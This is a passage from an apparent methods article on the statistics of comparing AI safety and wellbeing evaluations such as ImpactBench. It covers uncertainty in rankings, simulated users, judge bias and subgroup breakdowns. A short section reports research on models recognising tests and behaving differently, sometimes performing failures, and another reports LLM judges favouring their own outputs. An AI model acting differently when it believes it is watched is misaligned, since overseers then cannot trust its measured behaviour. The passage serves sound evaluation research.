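| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 2–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 2–4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.5% | 6–7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.9% | 6–7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.5% | 8–9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 8–9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8% | 10 |

Models from different developers probably have less similar results than Terra and Luna, so pairing would help less and the real ranges may be wider. With a standard error of 1.3 points, Terra's range would grow to 1–3. The ranges also assume fixed weights, and different weights can reorder the models.

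An evaluator can instead rank the models in every bootstrap resample and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This is easy but can be unreliable when models are nearly tied, because the resamples reflect whatever order the models happened to have in the original data.

The top-ranked model's score tends to be too high because luck can help a model come first. Suppose ten models all have a true pass rate of 80%, and each is tested on its own 400 conversations. The standard error is 2 points, and the highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the winner appears to pass about 83%. If the models share scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the average excess falls to about 2.2 points. The same bias occurs when a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best result. Testing the winner again on new scenarios gives an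 unbiased score, as long as the evaluator reports the new result whatever it is.

### Differences that matter

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If two models each go through 100,000 separate conversations and pass about 75% of them, a gap of half a percentage point is significant, although few users would notice it. Near 100%, a similar gap can be serious. A model that passes 99.5% of conversations fails five times as often as one that passes 99.9%. The odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of passing by the other's, distinguishes these cases. It is about 5 for pass rates of 99.9% and 99.5%, and about 1.03 for 75.5% and 75%. Bowyer and colleagues' method gives an interval for the odds ratio from the same posterior draws.

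Evaluators can decide before the test how large a gap would affect a decision. Suppose that gap is 2 points for someone choosing between Terra and Luna. On the positive metrics, the whole interval (−1.3 to 1.7) lies within 2 points of zero, so the models are close enough to treat as equal for this purpose. On the negative metrics, the interval (0.4 to 3.8) excludes zero, so Terra is probably better, but its lead could be smaller or larger than 2 points.

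A gain on one measure can also come with a loss on a more important one. In Wind and colleagues' study, replacing simple retrieval with a multi-step search raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but the share of answers that were wrong, clinically risky and consistently repeated across runs rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. Even if both changes are real, a hospital might reasonably prefer simple retrieval.

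## Whether two models' pass rates measure the same thing

A significance test can show that a gap between two pass rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that it comes from a difference between the models. The evaluation may have put one model under more pressure, graded it more leniently or run it with different settings. A larger sample would make a gap caused this way more statistically significant, but wouldn't correct it.

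*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The paper is about attack success rates, which measure how often deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave succeed, but the conditions apply equally to pass rates. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate.

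### Conversations that adapt to the model

ImpactBench's simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message, so a model's own replies affect how much pressure it faces. In one case that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe, the user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable job against an offer in another city. Terra began well, with a framework for comparing the two. When the user grew frustrated with this conditional advice and demanded a definite answer, Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." A model whose first reply satisfied the user might never have faced that demand.

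Suppose models A and B both have a 15% chance of giving in whenever a user pushes. A's replies satisfy the user after two pushes, while B's replies lead the user to push five times. A passes $0.85^2$, or 72%, of its conversations and B passes $0.85^5$, or 44%, although they are equally likely to resist each push.

Whether this gap is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If it is how conversations with each model usually turn out, the extra pushes belong in the result, provided that real users would react in the same way. If it is how well each model resists the same pressure, the test is unfair to B.

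Repeated conversations covered the same objectives more consistently with ImpactBench's anchors (6.1% disagreement) than without them (18.9%), but this check doesn't measure how much the conversations differ between target models. Coverage is also a coarse measure, because two learners who mention the enrolment deadline at turn three count as the same even if one mentions it in passing and the other begs for an answer. A more direct check would be to compare experts' ratings of the pressure on different target models, with enough conversations for each.

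The model playing the user can also change the result, so *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats it as part of the measuring apparatus. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as a customer-service agent on 115 retail tasks from the benchmark τ-Bench and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is averaged over only three runs, with a standard deviation of more than 3 points.

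A simulated user distorts comparisons between models when it raises some models' pass rates more than others'. If it raised every model's rate by nine points, the gaps between them would stay the same. Seshadri and colleagues varied the customer for a single agent, so their result can't show whether rankings would change. But in the earlier Bloom example, the gap between two target models did depend on which model played the user.

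Checking that a simulated user is realistic may not reveal this problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the simulated user gave one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of tests for user simulators detected the bias. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play ImpactBench's users because five experts, who did not know which model was which, rated it the most realistic of six candidates. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it doesn't test whether the simulator treats all target models alike.

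Simulated users also differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. ImpactBench instructs its simulated user to persist, so its users may push back more than people do.

An average can hide these differences. Seshadri and colleagues gave people 18 tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. Its success rate with participants in the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%. But on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Part of the rise from 0% to 30.8% is probably chance, because an agent that fails a task in five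 simulated runs might pass in a sixth. Two agents with different strengths could therefore swap ranks when they are tested with people instead of simulated users.

An evaluator can put every model under identical pressure by saving a conversation up to a chosen turn and having each model write the next reply. But each model then has to continue a conversation that its own replies might never have led to.

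### Judges and simulators that are also being tested

GPT-5.6 Luna judges every ImpactBench conversation, including its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user even when it is also the target model. Other OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote the scenarios and drafted the metrics. The four models under test from these two companies took the top four places on the positive metrics and four of the top five on the negative ones. They may be better, but the evaluation could also be biased towards models from these companies.

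Judges do sometimes favour their own work, even when they only answer yes or no. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge one another's outputs, and their own, against lists of separate criteria. Their main measure is the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly passes in its own outputs}}{\text{the same share in outputs from unrelated models}}.$$

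A judge that is equally lenient with every model has a ratio of 1. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes each test, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. This may be because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs that were similarly hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but it was zero in the easiest group.

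HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, is closer to ImpactBench because many of its criteria require judgement. It has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its usual leniency would explain. For Gemma 3 4B, the excess was nearly 11 points. Not every model favoured itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93 and Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.71, was stricter with itself than with others. The published intervals for these ratios are probably too narrow, because the bootstrap resampled individual verdicts without accounting for the clustering of criteria within conversations.

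A self-preference bias as large as GPT-5's could account for Luna's leads of 2.0 points over Grok 4.6 and 2.7 points over Claude Sonnet 5 on the negative metrics. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were especially prone to self-preference on criteria describing bad behaviour, even though they could not see how each criterion counted towards the score. Hiding the metrics' polarity from Luna may therefore not prevent the bias.

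The effect on Terra is harder to predict. GPT-5 scored gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, 1.5 points lower than its usual leniency would imply. If Luna likewise favours itself but not its relatives, Terra's real lead over Luna is larger than the published one. If Luna favours the whole family, both models' pass rates are too high relative to those of the other eight.

Measuring favouritism requires care, because a judge may rate its own family highly for good reason. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing each judge's scores with reference judgements of quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, keep the responses fixed and change the judge. They asked models from four open-weight families to choose between pairs of responses. Let $P(j,f)$ be the average share of support that judge family $j$ gives to responses from family $f$. The extra support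 from a family's own judge is

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j,f).$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62.0% support, 7.6 points above the other three judges' average of 54.4%. The Yi judge favoured Yi's responses by the same margin. A simpler calculation, which compares how one judge treats different families, made Qwen look strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), mainly because Qwen's responses were better. By the first method, all four judges favoured their own family's responses, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. These figures may overstate the risk for ImpactBench, because Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two responses than when they checked criteria one at a time.

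The same approach would work for ImpactBench. An evaluator could have a model from an unrelated developer rejudge the saved conversations. Suppose Luna passes 68% of Terra's conversations and 64% of Claude Sonnet 5's, while the new judge passes 61% and 62%. The new judge is stricter with both models, but it lowers Terra's pass rate by 7 points and Sonnet's by only 2. Changing the judge therefore turns Terra's 4-point lead into a 1-point deficit.

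Rejudging could not show which judge was right, because the new judge might be biased against OpenAI's models or better at noticing Terra's kind of failure. Distinguishing these explanations requires careful human labels. If judges from several families agreed on the order, however, favouritism by Luna would be an unlikely cause. Taking a panel's majority vote reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate it.

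None of this would reveal bias from the simulated user, because the saved conversations already contain its effects. As the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 5 might respond more easily to its own style or be better at finding its own weak points. To detect such a bias, the evaluator would have to rerun at least a sample of scenarios with another model as the user and check whether Sonnet's results changed more than the other models' results.

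### Safe or merely incapable

Some models avoid harm because they can do very little. An agent that can't find the payment button will never make an unauthorised payment, so it will get a high pass rate on a test that counts only harmful outcomes as failures.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separate the two cases with PhoneSafety, a benchmark of 700 risky moments from real phone use. In one, a user has asked an agent to download a song, and the screen shows a subscription page. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap "subscribe". An agent might also tap somewhere irrelevant or leave the page, which does no harm but shows no judgement either. Tang and colleagues put every response into one of these three categories and also calculate the share of relevant actions that were safe:

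$$\text{conditional safety} = \frac{\text{safe}}{\text{safe} + \text{unsafe}}.$$

The table shows four of the eight models tested. The "harmless" column is the sum of safe actions and responses with no useful action.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | No useful action | Harmless | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |
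| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 65.2% | 31.4% |

AutoGLM caused harmful outcomes slightly less often than Gemini, but it chose the safe action less than a third as often. In another test, Tang and colleagues removed the agents' screenshots of the phone's screen. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, while responses with no useful action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. If only harmful outcomes count, the agents therefore score as safer without the screenshots.

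Across the eight models, performance on ordinary phone tasks had a correlation of 0.906 with the ability to take any relevant action, which supports Tang and colleagues' reading of the third category as mostly a sign of limited ability. Its correlation with conditional safety was only 0.239, and they conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices. This second correlation is less informative, because with eight models its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81.

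Conditional safety is calculated over different moments for each model. AutoGLM's 66.7% comes from roughly 195 moments in which it did something relevant, and Gemini's 85.7% comes from about 495. AutoGLM may have acted mainly in the easier cases, so a fairer comparison would use only the moments in which both models acted and report the share of moments this excludes.

In conversation tests, a model that gives vague or confused answers can pass negative metrics through incapacity, but it would tend to fail the positive ones. In ImpactBench, the models that did badly on one set of metrics generally did badly on the other, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last on both. Incapacity therefore doesn't obviously explain that ranking, although it could still affect individual metrics.

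### Settings and safeguards

A pass rate describes a model under particular settings. For ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested models through their developers' APIs, with no system prompt unless the scenario supplied one. They caution that finished products may add instructions, memory and safeguards, and that some have learning or children's modes that the APIs do not offer. If one company built a safety filter into its API and another added an equally good filter only in its app, the first company would score higher on ImpactBench even if the two apps were equally safe.

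The same change in settings can affect models differently. Tang and colleagues reran part of their test with a prompt that let agents act without asking again if the user's instruction gave enough authority. The share of responses with no useful action rose from 30.0% to 46.5% for Gemini but fell from 37.7% to 34.5% for GPT-5.5. By this measure, Gemini was more capable under the original prompt, but GPT-5.5 was more capable under the new one.

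A comparison can be unfair even when both models use the same settings. Evaluators can often choose how much a model reasons before replying, but each developer defines its own levels, so "high" may mean different amounts for different models. An evaluator could use each model's default, which is closer to what most users get, or give every model the same budget of words or money. These options measure different things, and the evaluator should state which one the comparison is meant to measure. If there is no clear reason to prefer one setting, the evaluator can test both models under several to see whether their ranking changes.

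### Models that recognise a test

Two models can also differ in how often they recognise that a conversation is a test. Suppose both pass 60% of the conversations they take to be real and 95% of those they recognise as tests. If model A recognises 40% of the tests and model B recognises 5%, A's pass rate is $0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 95$, or 74%, and B's is 62%. A looks 12 points better, although users would notice no difference.

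Recognising a test can also lower a model's pass rate. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research in which some models misbehaved despite knowing they were in a test, as if performing the failure that the researchers were looking for. They could not determine how often ImpactBench's target models recognised the test, or whether some of the failures were performed in this way. To limit the problem, they added directions to the simulated user's instructions and scanned the conversations for leaked text from those instructions. This removes one obvious sign of a test, but an unusually persistent user might be another.

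Evaluators can ask a judge to flag conversations in which the model mentions being tested, as Bloom does, and compare the models' pass rates with and without those conversations. This misses cases where a model suspects a test but doesn't say so. Removing the flagged conversations can also leave the two models with different sets of scenarios, so the comparison should use only scenarios that remain for both.

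### Rates from different reports

All these problems can occur even when one evaluator tests every model in the same way. Comparing pass rates from two developers' reports adds differences in definitions, scenarios, judges and counting rules.

Different counting rules alone can produce large gaps between pass rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures could not show which method was more effective.

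If a model fails 5% of its conversations, running each scenario once would give a pass rate of about 95%. The same model's pass^10 could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on how the failures are spread across scenarios. A reader can't convert one figure into the other without the results for each scenario.

Developers count in different ways, as the Anthropic and OpenAI results discussed earlier show. Their error bars can also mean different things. For example, Anthropic has used a bootstrap within problems, which reflects the noise between runs but not the choice of problems, so the resulting intervals are not comparable with those that resample whole scenarios or metrics.

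Even if two reports use the same counting rule, their test items may not measure what the label suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that another study had classed as prohibited political activity. They found one clear violation of the company's policy, seven borderline cases and two clearly allowed requests. Answering the allowed requests is not unsafe, but a model that did so would score worse than one that refused. The two reports' judges may also have different error rates, which can create a gap in pass rates between equally good models.

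To check whether two published rates are comparable, a reader needs to know what each report counted as a failure, what population of situations the scenarios represent, what settings and resources the test allowed, how the report combined repeated runs, and the judge's error rates on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues often found definitions ambiguous and the relevant calculations missing from the published code. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) summarises them as concluding that valid comparisons are rarely possible, but notes that the argument is qualitative. They illustrate the problems with well-known studies and some new experiments, and do not estimate what share of published comparisons fail.

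Better statistical analysis usually can't make two developers' pass rates comparable afterwards unless both kept detailed records of each run. If they kept the full conversations, an outside evaluator could apply the same judge and counting rule to both sets, although the scenarios and simulated users would still differ. Running both models through the same test is more reliable. Until someone does that, a gap between the published rates is a reason to run the test, but only weak evidence about which model behaves better.

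## Breakdowns by user group, topic and language

A model's overall pass rate is an average over many kinds of user and request. A school choosing a tutoring assistant cares about teenagers and homework, while a clinic may care about health questions in Hindi. Evaluators therefore break down results by user group, topic and language. Each group has fewer conversations than the whole test, so its pass rate is less certain than the overall one. Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will have an unusually high or low pass rate by chance.

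### Weak groups inside a good total

If a group supplies a share $w$ of the conversations, the overall pass rate is

$$p = w\,p_{\text{group}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{rest}}.$$

A model could fail every conversation in a group that makes up 16% of the test and still score about 80% overall if it passed 95% of the rest.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case. It tested an LLM judge on 485 tasks from RewardBench 2, a collection of questions with answers already labelled as better or worse. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and it met the standard if the lower bound for its rate of choosing the better answer was at least 75%. Under the stricter of two sets of instructions, it met the standard, choosing correctly in 773 of 970 comparisons (80%). But on the 77 tasks about following precise instructions, it chose correctly in only 58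 of 154 comparisons (38%), compared with 88% on all the other tasks.

Usami and colleagues give no interval for the 38%. Treating the two orders of each task as a single observation gives a Wilson interval of about 28% to 49%. That is far below 75%, even allowing for 38% being the lowest of 12 rates (six types of task under two sets of instructions). The study counts both ties and wrong choices as failures, so some of the failures may have been ties.

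A total can also make a problem look more general than it is. In another experiment, Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 pairs of identical answers, for which the right verdict is a tie. It wrongly preferred one answer in all 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces, and correctly called a tie in all 40 pairs with ordinary text. The overall error rate of 67% combines a rate of 100% on blank answers with a rate of 0% on ordinary text.

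### ImpactBench's results by topic

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sort ImpactBench's metrics into 14 topics. Across the ten models, pass rates on positive metrics ranged from 45.9% for learning and skill development to 80.6% for privacy and security. These two topics also had the lowest and highest pass rates on negative metrics, at 16.3% and 72.8%. The table gives pass rates and 95% intervals for five of the topics.

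| Topic | Positive metrics | Negative metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% (35.3 to 56.5) | 16.3% (8.8 to 24.3) |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% (49.2 to 62.5) | 43.9% (36.9 to 50.8) |
| Social relationships | 67.0% (62.2 to 72.1) | 53.9% (49.4 to 58.3) |
| Culture and identity | 70.8% (63.5 to 77.5) | 36.1% (27.5 to 45.1) |
| Law | 75.5% (68.2 to 82.4) | 52.8% (44.7 to 60.3) |

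Pass rates on some topics differ between positive and negative metrics. On physical health, models passed 72.9% of conversations on positive metrics but only 34.9% on negative ones, mostly because they offered diagnoses or recommended medication without a clinician's involvement. On bias and discrimination, the pass rate was lower on positive metrics (62.2%) than on negative ones (67.6%). Models usually avoided biased behaviour but less often did anything to support fairness.

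The topic can also matter a great deal when choosing a model. On the negative metrics for social relationships, which cover behaviours like taking sides or encouraging isolation, the ten models' pass rates ranged from 17.3% to 83.3%, so the average of 53.9% poorly describes the models at either extreme.

The interval for learning is more than four times as wide as the one for all positive metrics (66.2% to 71.0%), mainly because a topic has fewer metrics than the whole suite. In Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula, the variance of a group's average is inversely proportional to the number of tasks in the group, which here correspond to metrics. The overall negative rate of 53.1% has an interval of 50.4% to 55.6%, which implies a standard error of 1.3 points with 349 metrics. If the metrics in a smaller topic vary as much as the rest, its margin of error would be roughly as follows.

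| Negative metrics in the topic | Conversations, all ten models | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 349 (all) | 20,940 | ±2.6 points |
| 100 | 6,000 | ±4.9 points |
| 25 | 1,500 | ±10 points |
| 7 | 420 | ±18 points |
| 3 | 180 | ±28 points |

Creativity has only three negative metrics. Models passed about 36% of those conversations, compared with 80.5% of the positive ones, the largest difference between polarities in any topic. The formula for unrelated conversations would give a margin of 7 points for 180 conversations, but the margin for creativity in general is closer to 28. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because three metrics give only ten different resamples, and the 95% interval runs from the lowest metric's pass rate to the highest. If the metrics' rates are spread symmetrically around the true average, that interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

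We can be fairly confident that models did worse on learning than on most other topics, because the upper end of the learning interval is almost ten points below the lower end of the interval for all positive metrics. We can be less confident that learning was the worst topic, because environmental information had a positive rate of 47.9% from even fewer metrics (seven, counting both polarities).

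Topics overlap because one metric can belong to several. For example, a metric about financial decisions counts towards both "career and finance" and "cognition and judgment". The three broad areas above the topics (psychological, physical and social) have 305, 84 and 126 positive metrics, a sum of 515, but the suite contains only 460. An evaluator therefore cannot recover the total by averaging the topics, and a single faulty metric can lower several topics at once. If the seven negative metrics that every model failed all belong to the psychological area, leaving them out would raise that area's negative rate from 44.6% to 46.9%. To compare two topics that share metrics, an evaluator should calculate both from the same bootstrap resamples, as when comparing two models on the same scenarios.

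### Teenagers and adults

On ImpactBench's negative metrics, pass rates were 2.7 percentage points higher with teenage users than with adults, or about 280 more passes out of 10,470 conversations. Pass rates on positive metrics were about the same for both age groups. Each model also tended to do well or badly on the same benchmarks with both age groups. The median within-model correlation between teenage and adult results across benchmarks was 0.81 for positive metrics and 0.86 for negative ones.

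Archiwaranguprok and colleagues nevertheless warn, based on individual metrics, that models support teenagers' independent reasoning less often and behave in ways that build dependence more often. Each metric has only 30 conversations per age group (three scenarios with ten models), so the percentages are easy to convert back into counts.

| Behaviour | Change in pass rate for teenagers | Passes lost out of 30 |
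|---|---|---|
| Offers small steps for the user to attempt | −26.7 points | 8 |
| Gives emotional support without building dependence | −20.0 points | 6 |
| Encourages users to reflect on their own reasoning | −10.0 points | 3 |
| Avoids claiming thoughts or feelings about the user | −10.0 points | 3 |
| Acknowledges legitimate trade-offs | −6.7 points | 2 |

A loss of two or three passes could easily be due to chance. The loss of eight is more interesting, but it comes from only three pairs of scenarios, and a single pair could account for all eight if its teenage version happened to be harder. An exact test that treats each pair as one observation cannot reach significance with three pairs. Even if all three favoured adults, the p-value would be $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or 25%.

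The metrics in the table also stand out partly because their gaps were large. They come from three benchmarks with 50 metrics between them. If models had a 60% chance of passing each conversation whatever the user's age, about one of the 50 metrics would still show a loss of eight or more passes for teenagers by chance. Clustering by scenario would make such losses more common.

The benchmark totals do not show a general decline in support for teenagers' reasoning. The first and third behaviours in the table belong to Cognitive Offloading Asymmetry, which tests whether models do users' thinking for them. Its positive rate was 1.2 points higher for teenagers, or about three more passes out of 240. Models passed these two metrics 11 fewer times for teenagers, so they must have passed the other six about 14 more times. In Emotional Dependence, the positive rate did fall, from 66.7% to 58.9%,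 but that is seven fewer passes out of 90, six of them on one metric.

The scenarios are matched, so both age groups are tested on the same metrics equally often, with the same reason for seeking help and the same hidden goal. A gap between the groups therefore can't come from giving teenagers harder topics. But the two versions of a scenario also differ in the user's circumstances and the wording of the planned turns, and the simulated user may push differently when it plays a teenager. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not isolate age as the cause.

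An evaluator could isolate the effect of a user's stated age by keeping every message identical except for the age and running each version several times. This would show how a model responds when told that the user is 15, but it would miss the ways in which teenagers' questions and writing differ from adults', which may matter more in practice. For a parent, the gap in pass rates between realistic teenage and adult conversations is probably more useful, even though it has mixed causes.

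### Comparing one gap with another

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the age difference varied across subjects. Their example is the gap on the negative Emotional Dependence metrics, which was smaller than the overall gap and had an interval that included zero. This is a common mistake in reading breakdowns, because a significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another don't show that the gaps differ. Emotional Dependence has 12 negative metrics and the other benchmarks have 337, so its interval would be about five times as wide even if its true gap were the same.

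The right test, called an interaction test, looks at the difference between the two gaps:

$$D = (p_{\text{teen},1} - p_{\text{adult},1}) - (p_{\text{teen},2} - p_{\text{adult},2}), \qquad \mathrm{SE}_D = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}.$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to two separate sets of metrics, and $\mathrm{SE}_1$ and $\mathrm{SE}_2$ are the standard errors of their age gaps. The second set should be all the other metrics rather than the whole suite, which would include the first set.

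In a hypothetical example, the gap is 1.5 points on Emotional Dependence, with a standard error of 4.2, and 2.7 points on the other metrics, with a standard error of 0.8. The interval for Emotional Dependence (−6.7 to 9.7 points) includes zero, while the interval for the other metrics (1.1 to 4.3) does not. But the difference between the two gaps is 1.2 points, with an interval of −7.2 to 9.6, so there is no evidence that Emotional Dependence is an exception. The data are compatible with a much larger gap on Emotional Dependence, or with one in the opposite direction.

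The mistake can also hide a real difference. Suppose one topic has a gap of +6 points and another has a gap of −6, each with a standard error of 3.5. Neither gap is significant, but the difference between them is 12 points with a standard error of 4.9, which is significant.

Interaction tests need a lot of data. If an evaluator splits a test into two equal halves, the gap in each half has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the overall gap, and the difference between those two gaps has a standard error twice that of the overall gap. Detecting a difference as large as the overall gap therefore takes four times as many conversations as detecting the overall gap.

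Whether the gap between user groups differs by topic can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one topic's pass rate is 90% for adults and 95% for teenagers, and another's is 50% and 68%. The gaps are 5 and 18 percentage points, but in both topics the odds of passing are about 2.1 times as high for teenagers. Percentage points are usually better for estimating how many users a difference affects, and odds are often better for comparing the effect of age on easy and hard topics.

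### Simpson's paradox

A model can do better than another in every group and still have a lower total. Take two models with these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy conversations | 90 of 100 (90%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |
| Hard conversations | 150 of 300 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All conversations | 240 of 400 (60%) | 295 of 400 (74%) |

A wins on both easy and hard conversations but loses overall by 14 points. This is Simpson's paradox, which the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951. It happens because each total is an average weighted by the model's mix of conversations, and three quarters of A's conversations were hard while three quarters of B's were easy.

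Standardisation removes the problem by using the same weights for both models:

$$S_j = \sum_g w_g\,\hat p_{jg}, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1,$$

where $\hat p_{jg}$ is model $j$'s pass rate in group $g$. If easy and hard conversations count equally, A scores 70% and B scores 62.5%. The 95% interval for A's lead of 7.5 points runs from 0.9 to 14.1, if all the conversations are unrelated. If 80% of real users have easy requests, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 82% and 76%. A wins under any shared weights because it is ahead in both groups, but the weights affect the size of its lead. When each model leads in one group, they can also decide the winner.

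The mix of tasks also affects a single model's pass rate. Reversing the proportions of hard and easy tasks in Milletarì and Kundu's example pool would raise the overall success rate from 35% to 65% without any change in the agent. The pass rate a developer reports can therefore rise between two versions of a test just because the new version has more easy tasks.

ImpactBench avoids this problem when comparing models, because every model goes through the same scenarios once. But a fair design can become unbalanced if the evaluator later excludes some conversations. Suppose models A and B each start with 300 easy and 300 hard conversations. A filter for suspected test awareness removes 200 of A's easy ones, and connection failures remove 200 of B's hard ones, which tend to be longer. This would leave the conversations in the table. The paradox can also arise when evaluators combine reports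 with different mixes of scenarios, or use records of real conversations in which people took their hardest problems to the model they trusted most.

Standardising suits groups that are fixed before the conversation starts, such as the user's age or the difficulty of the scenario, but it can mislead when the model's replies affect which group a conversation falls into. Suppose "easy" meant that the user stopped pushing after two turns. B might then have more easy conversations because its replies satisfied users sooner. Giving both models the same share of easy conversations would remove part of B's real advantage, so the unadjusted total would be the fairer comparison. The evaluator can't tell from the table which situation applies and has to know how the conversations ended up in each group.

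### Results by language

Breaking results down by language is especially difficult, because translating a test changes more than the user. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents by government bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in English and in translations into eight other languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information. In some, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained hidden malicious instructions, or the request was unclear enough to cause an accidental leak.

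Human annotators decided which tasks passed. Model A, a larger closed-weight model, had pass rates of about 33% to 57% across the languages, with an average of 46%. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, had rates of about 14% to 35%, with an average of 23%. Averaged over both models, the pass rate for English was about 40%, slightly higher than for the other languages, but only model A did better in English.

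Every figure comes from a single run. With 156 unrelated tasks, each of model A's rates has a margin of error of about 8 points. If its true rate were the same in all nine languages, sampling error alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 points between the highest and lowest measured rates. The observed gap is 24 points. For model B, the expected gap is about 10 points and the observed gap is 21. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of the variation, but it could easily change the order of languages with similar rates.

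A gap in pass rate between two languages combines the model's behaviour, the quality of the translation and the habits of the annotators, so it doesn't by itself show that the agents were less careful in one language. Seah and colleagues had to translate about 1,000 software tools as well as the tasks. Sometimes a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool failed. Different people also annotated each language, and some were readier than others to mark a task as impossible to assess. The pass rate appears to count these tasks against the model, because it divides by all tasks. If 10% of the tasks in one language were impossible to assess, a pass rate of 46% would correspond to 51% of the remaining tasks.

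Using one automated judge for every language would not have solved this. Seah and colleagues also had two language models judge the tasks. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Relying on their verdicts would have lowered the pass rate for Mandarin and raised it for most other languages, even if the agents behaved identically in every language. An evaluator needs human labels in every language to correct such errors, just as comparing models requires labels for every model.

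Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had more data for each language in *IndicSafe*. They wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, answered every version, and GPT-4o labelled the answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Within each model, the share of safe answers had a standard deviation of 4 to 14 points across languages. Sampling error with 500 prompts would account for at most about 2 points. (The abstract mentions a spread of more than 17%, which does not match these standard deviations.)

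Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a model's answers to a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. They describe this as identical prompts getting different judgements in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes, which exaggerates the effect of changing from one language to another. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it about 12% of the time, but any two would agree at least 70% of the time. Agreement across all groups falls as the number of groups rises, so a test with 30 languages would almost certainly look worse. Running the same prompt 12 times in one language would also produce some disagreement, because the models' answers vary between runs and the judge makes mistakes. Measuring that disagreement first would show how much the change of language adds.

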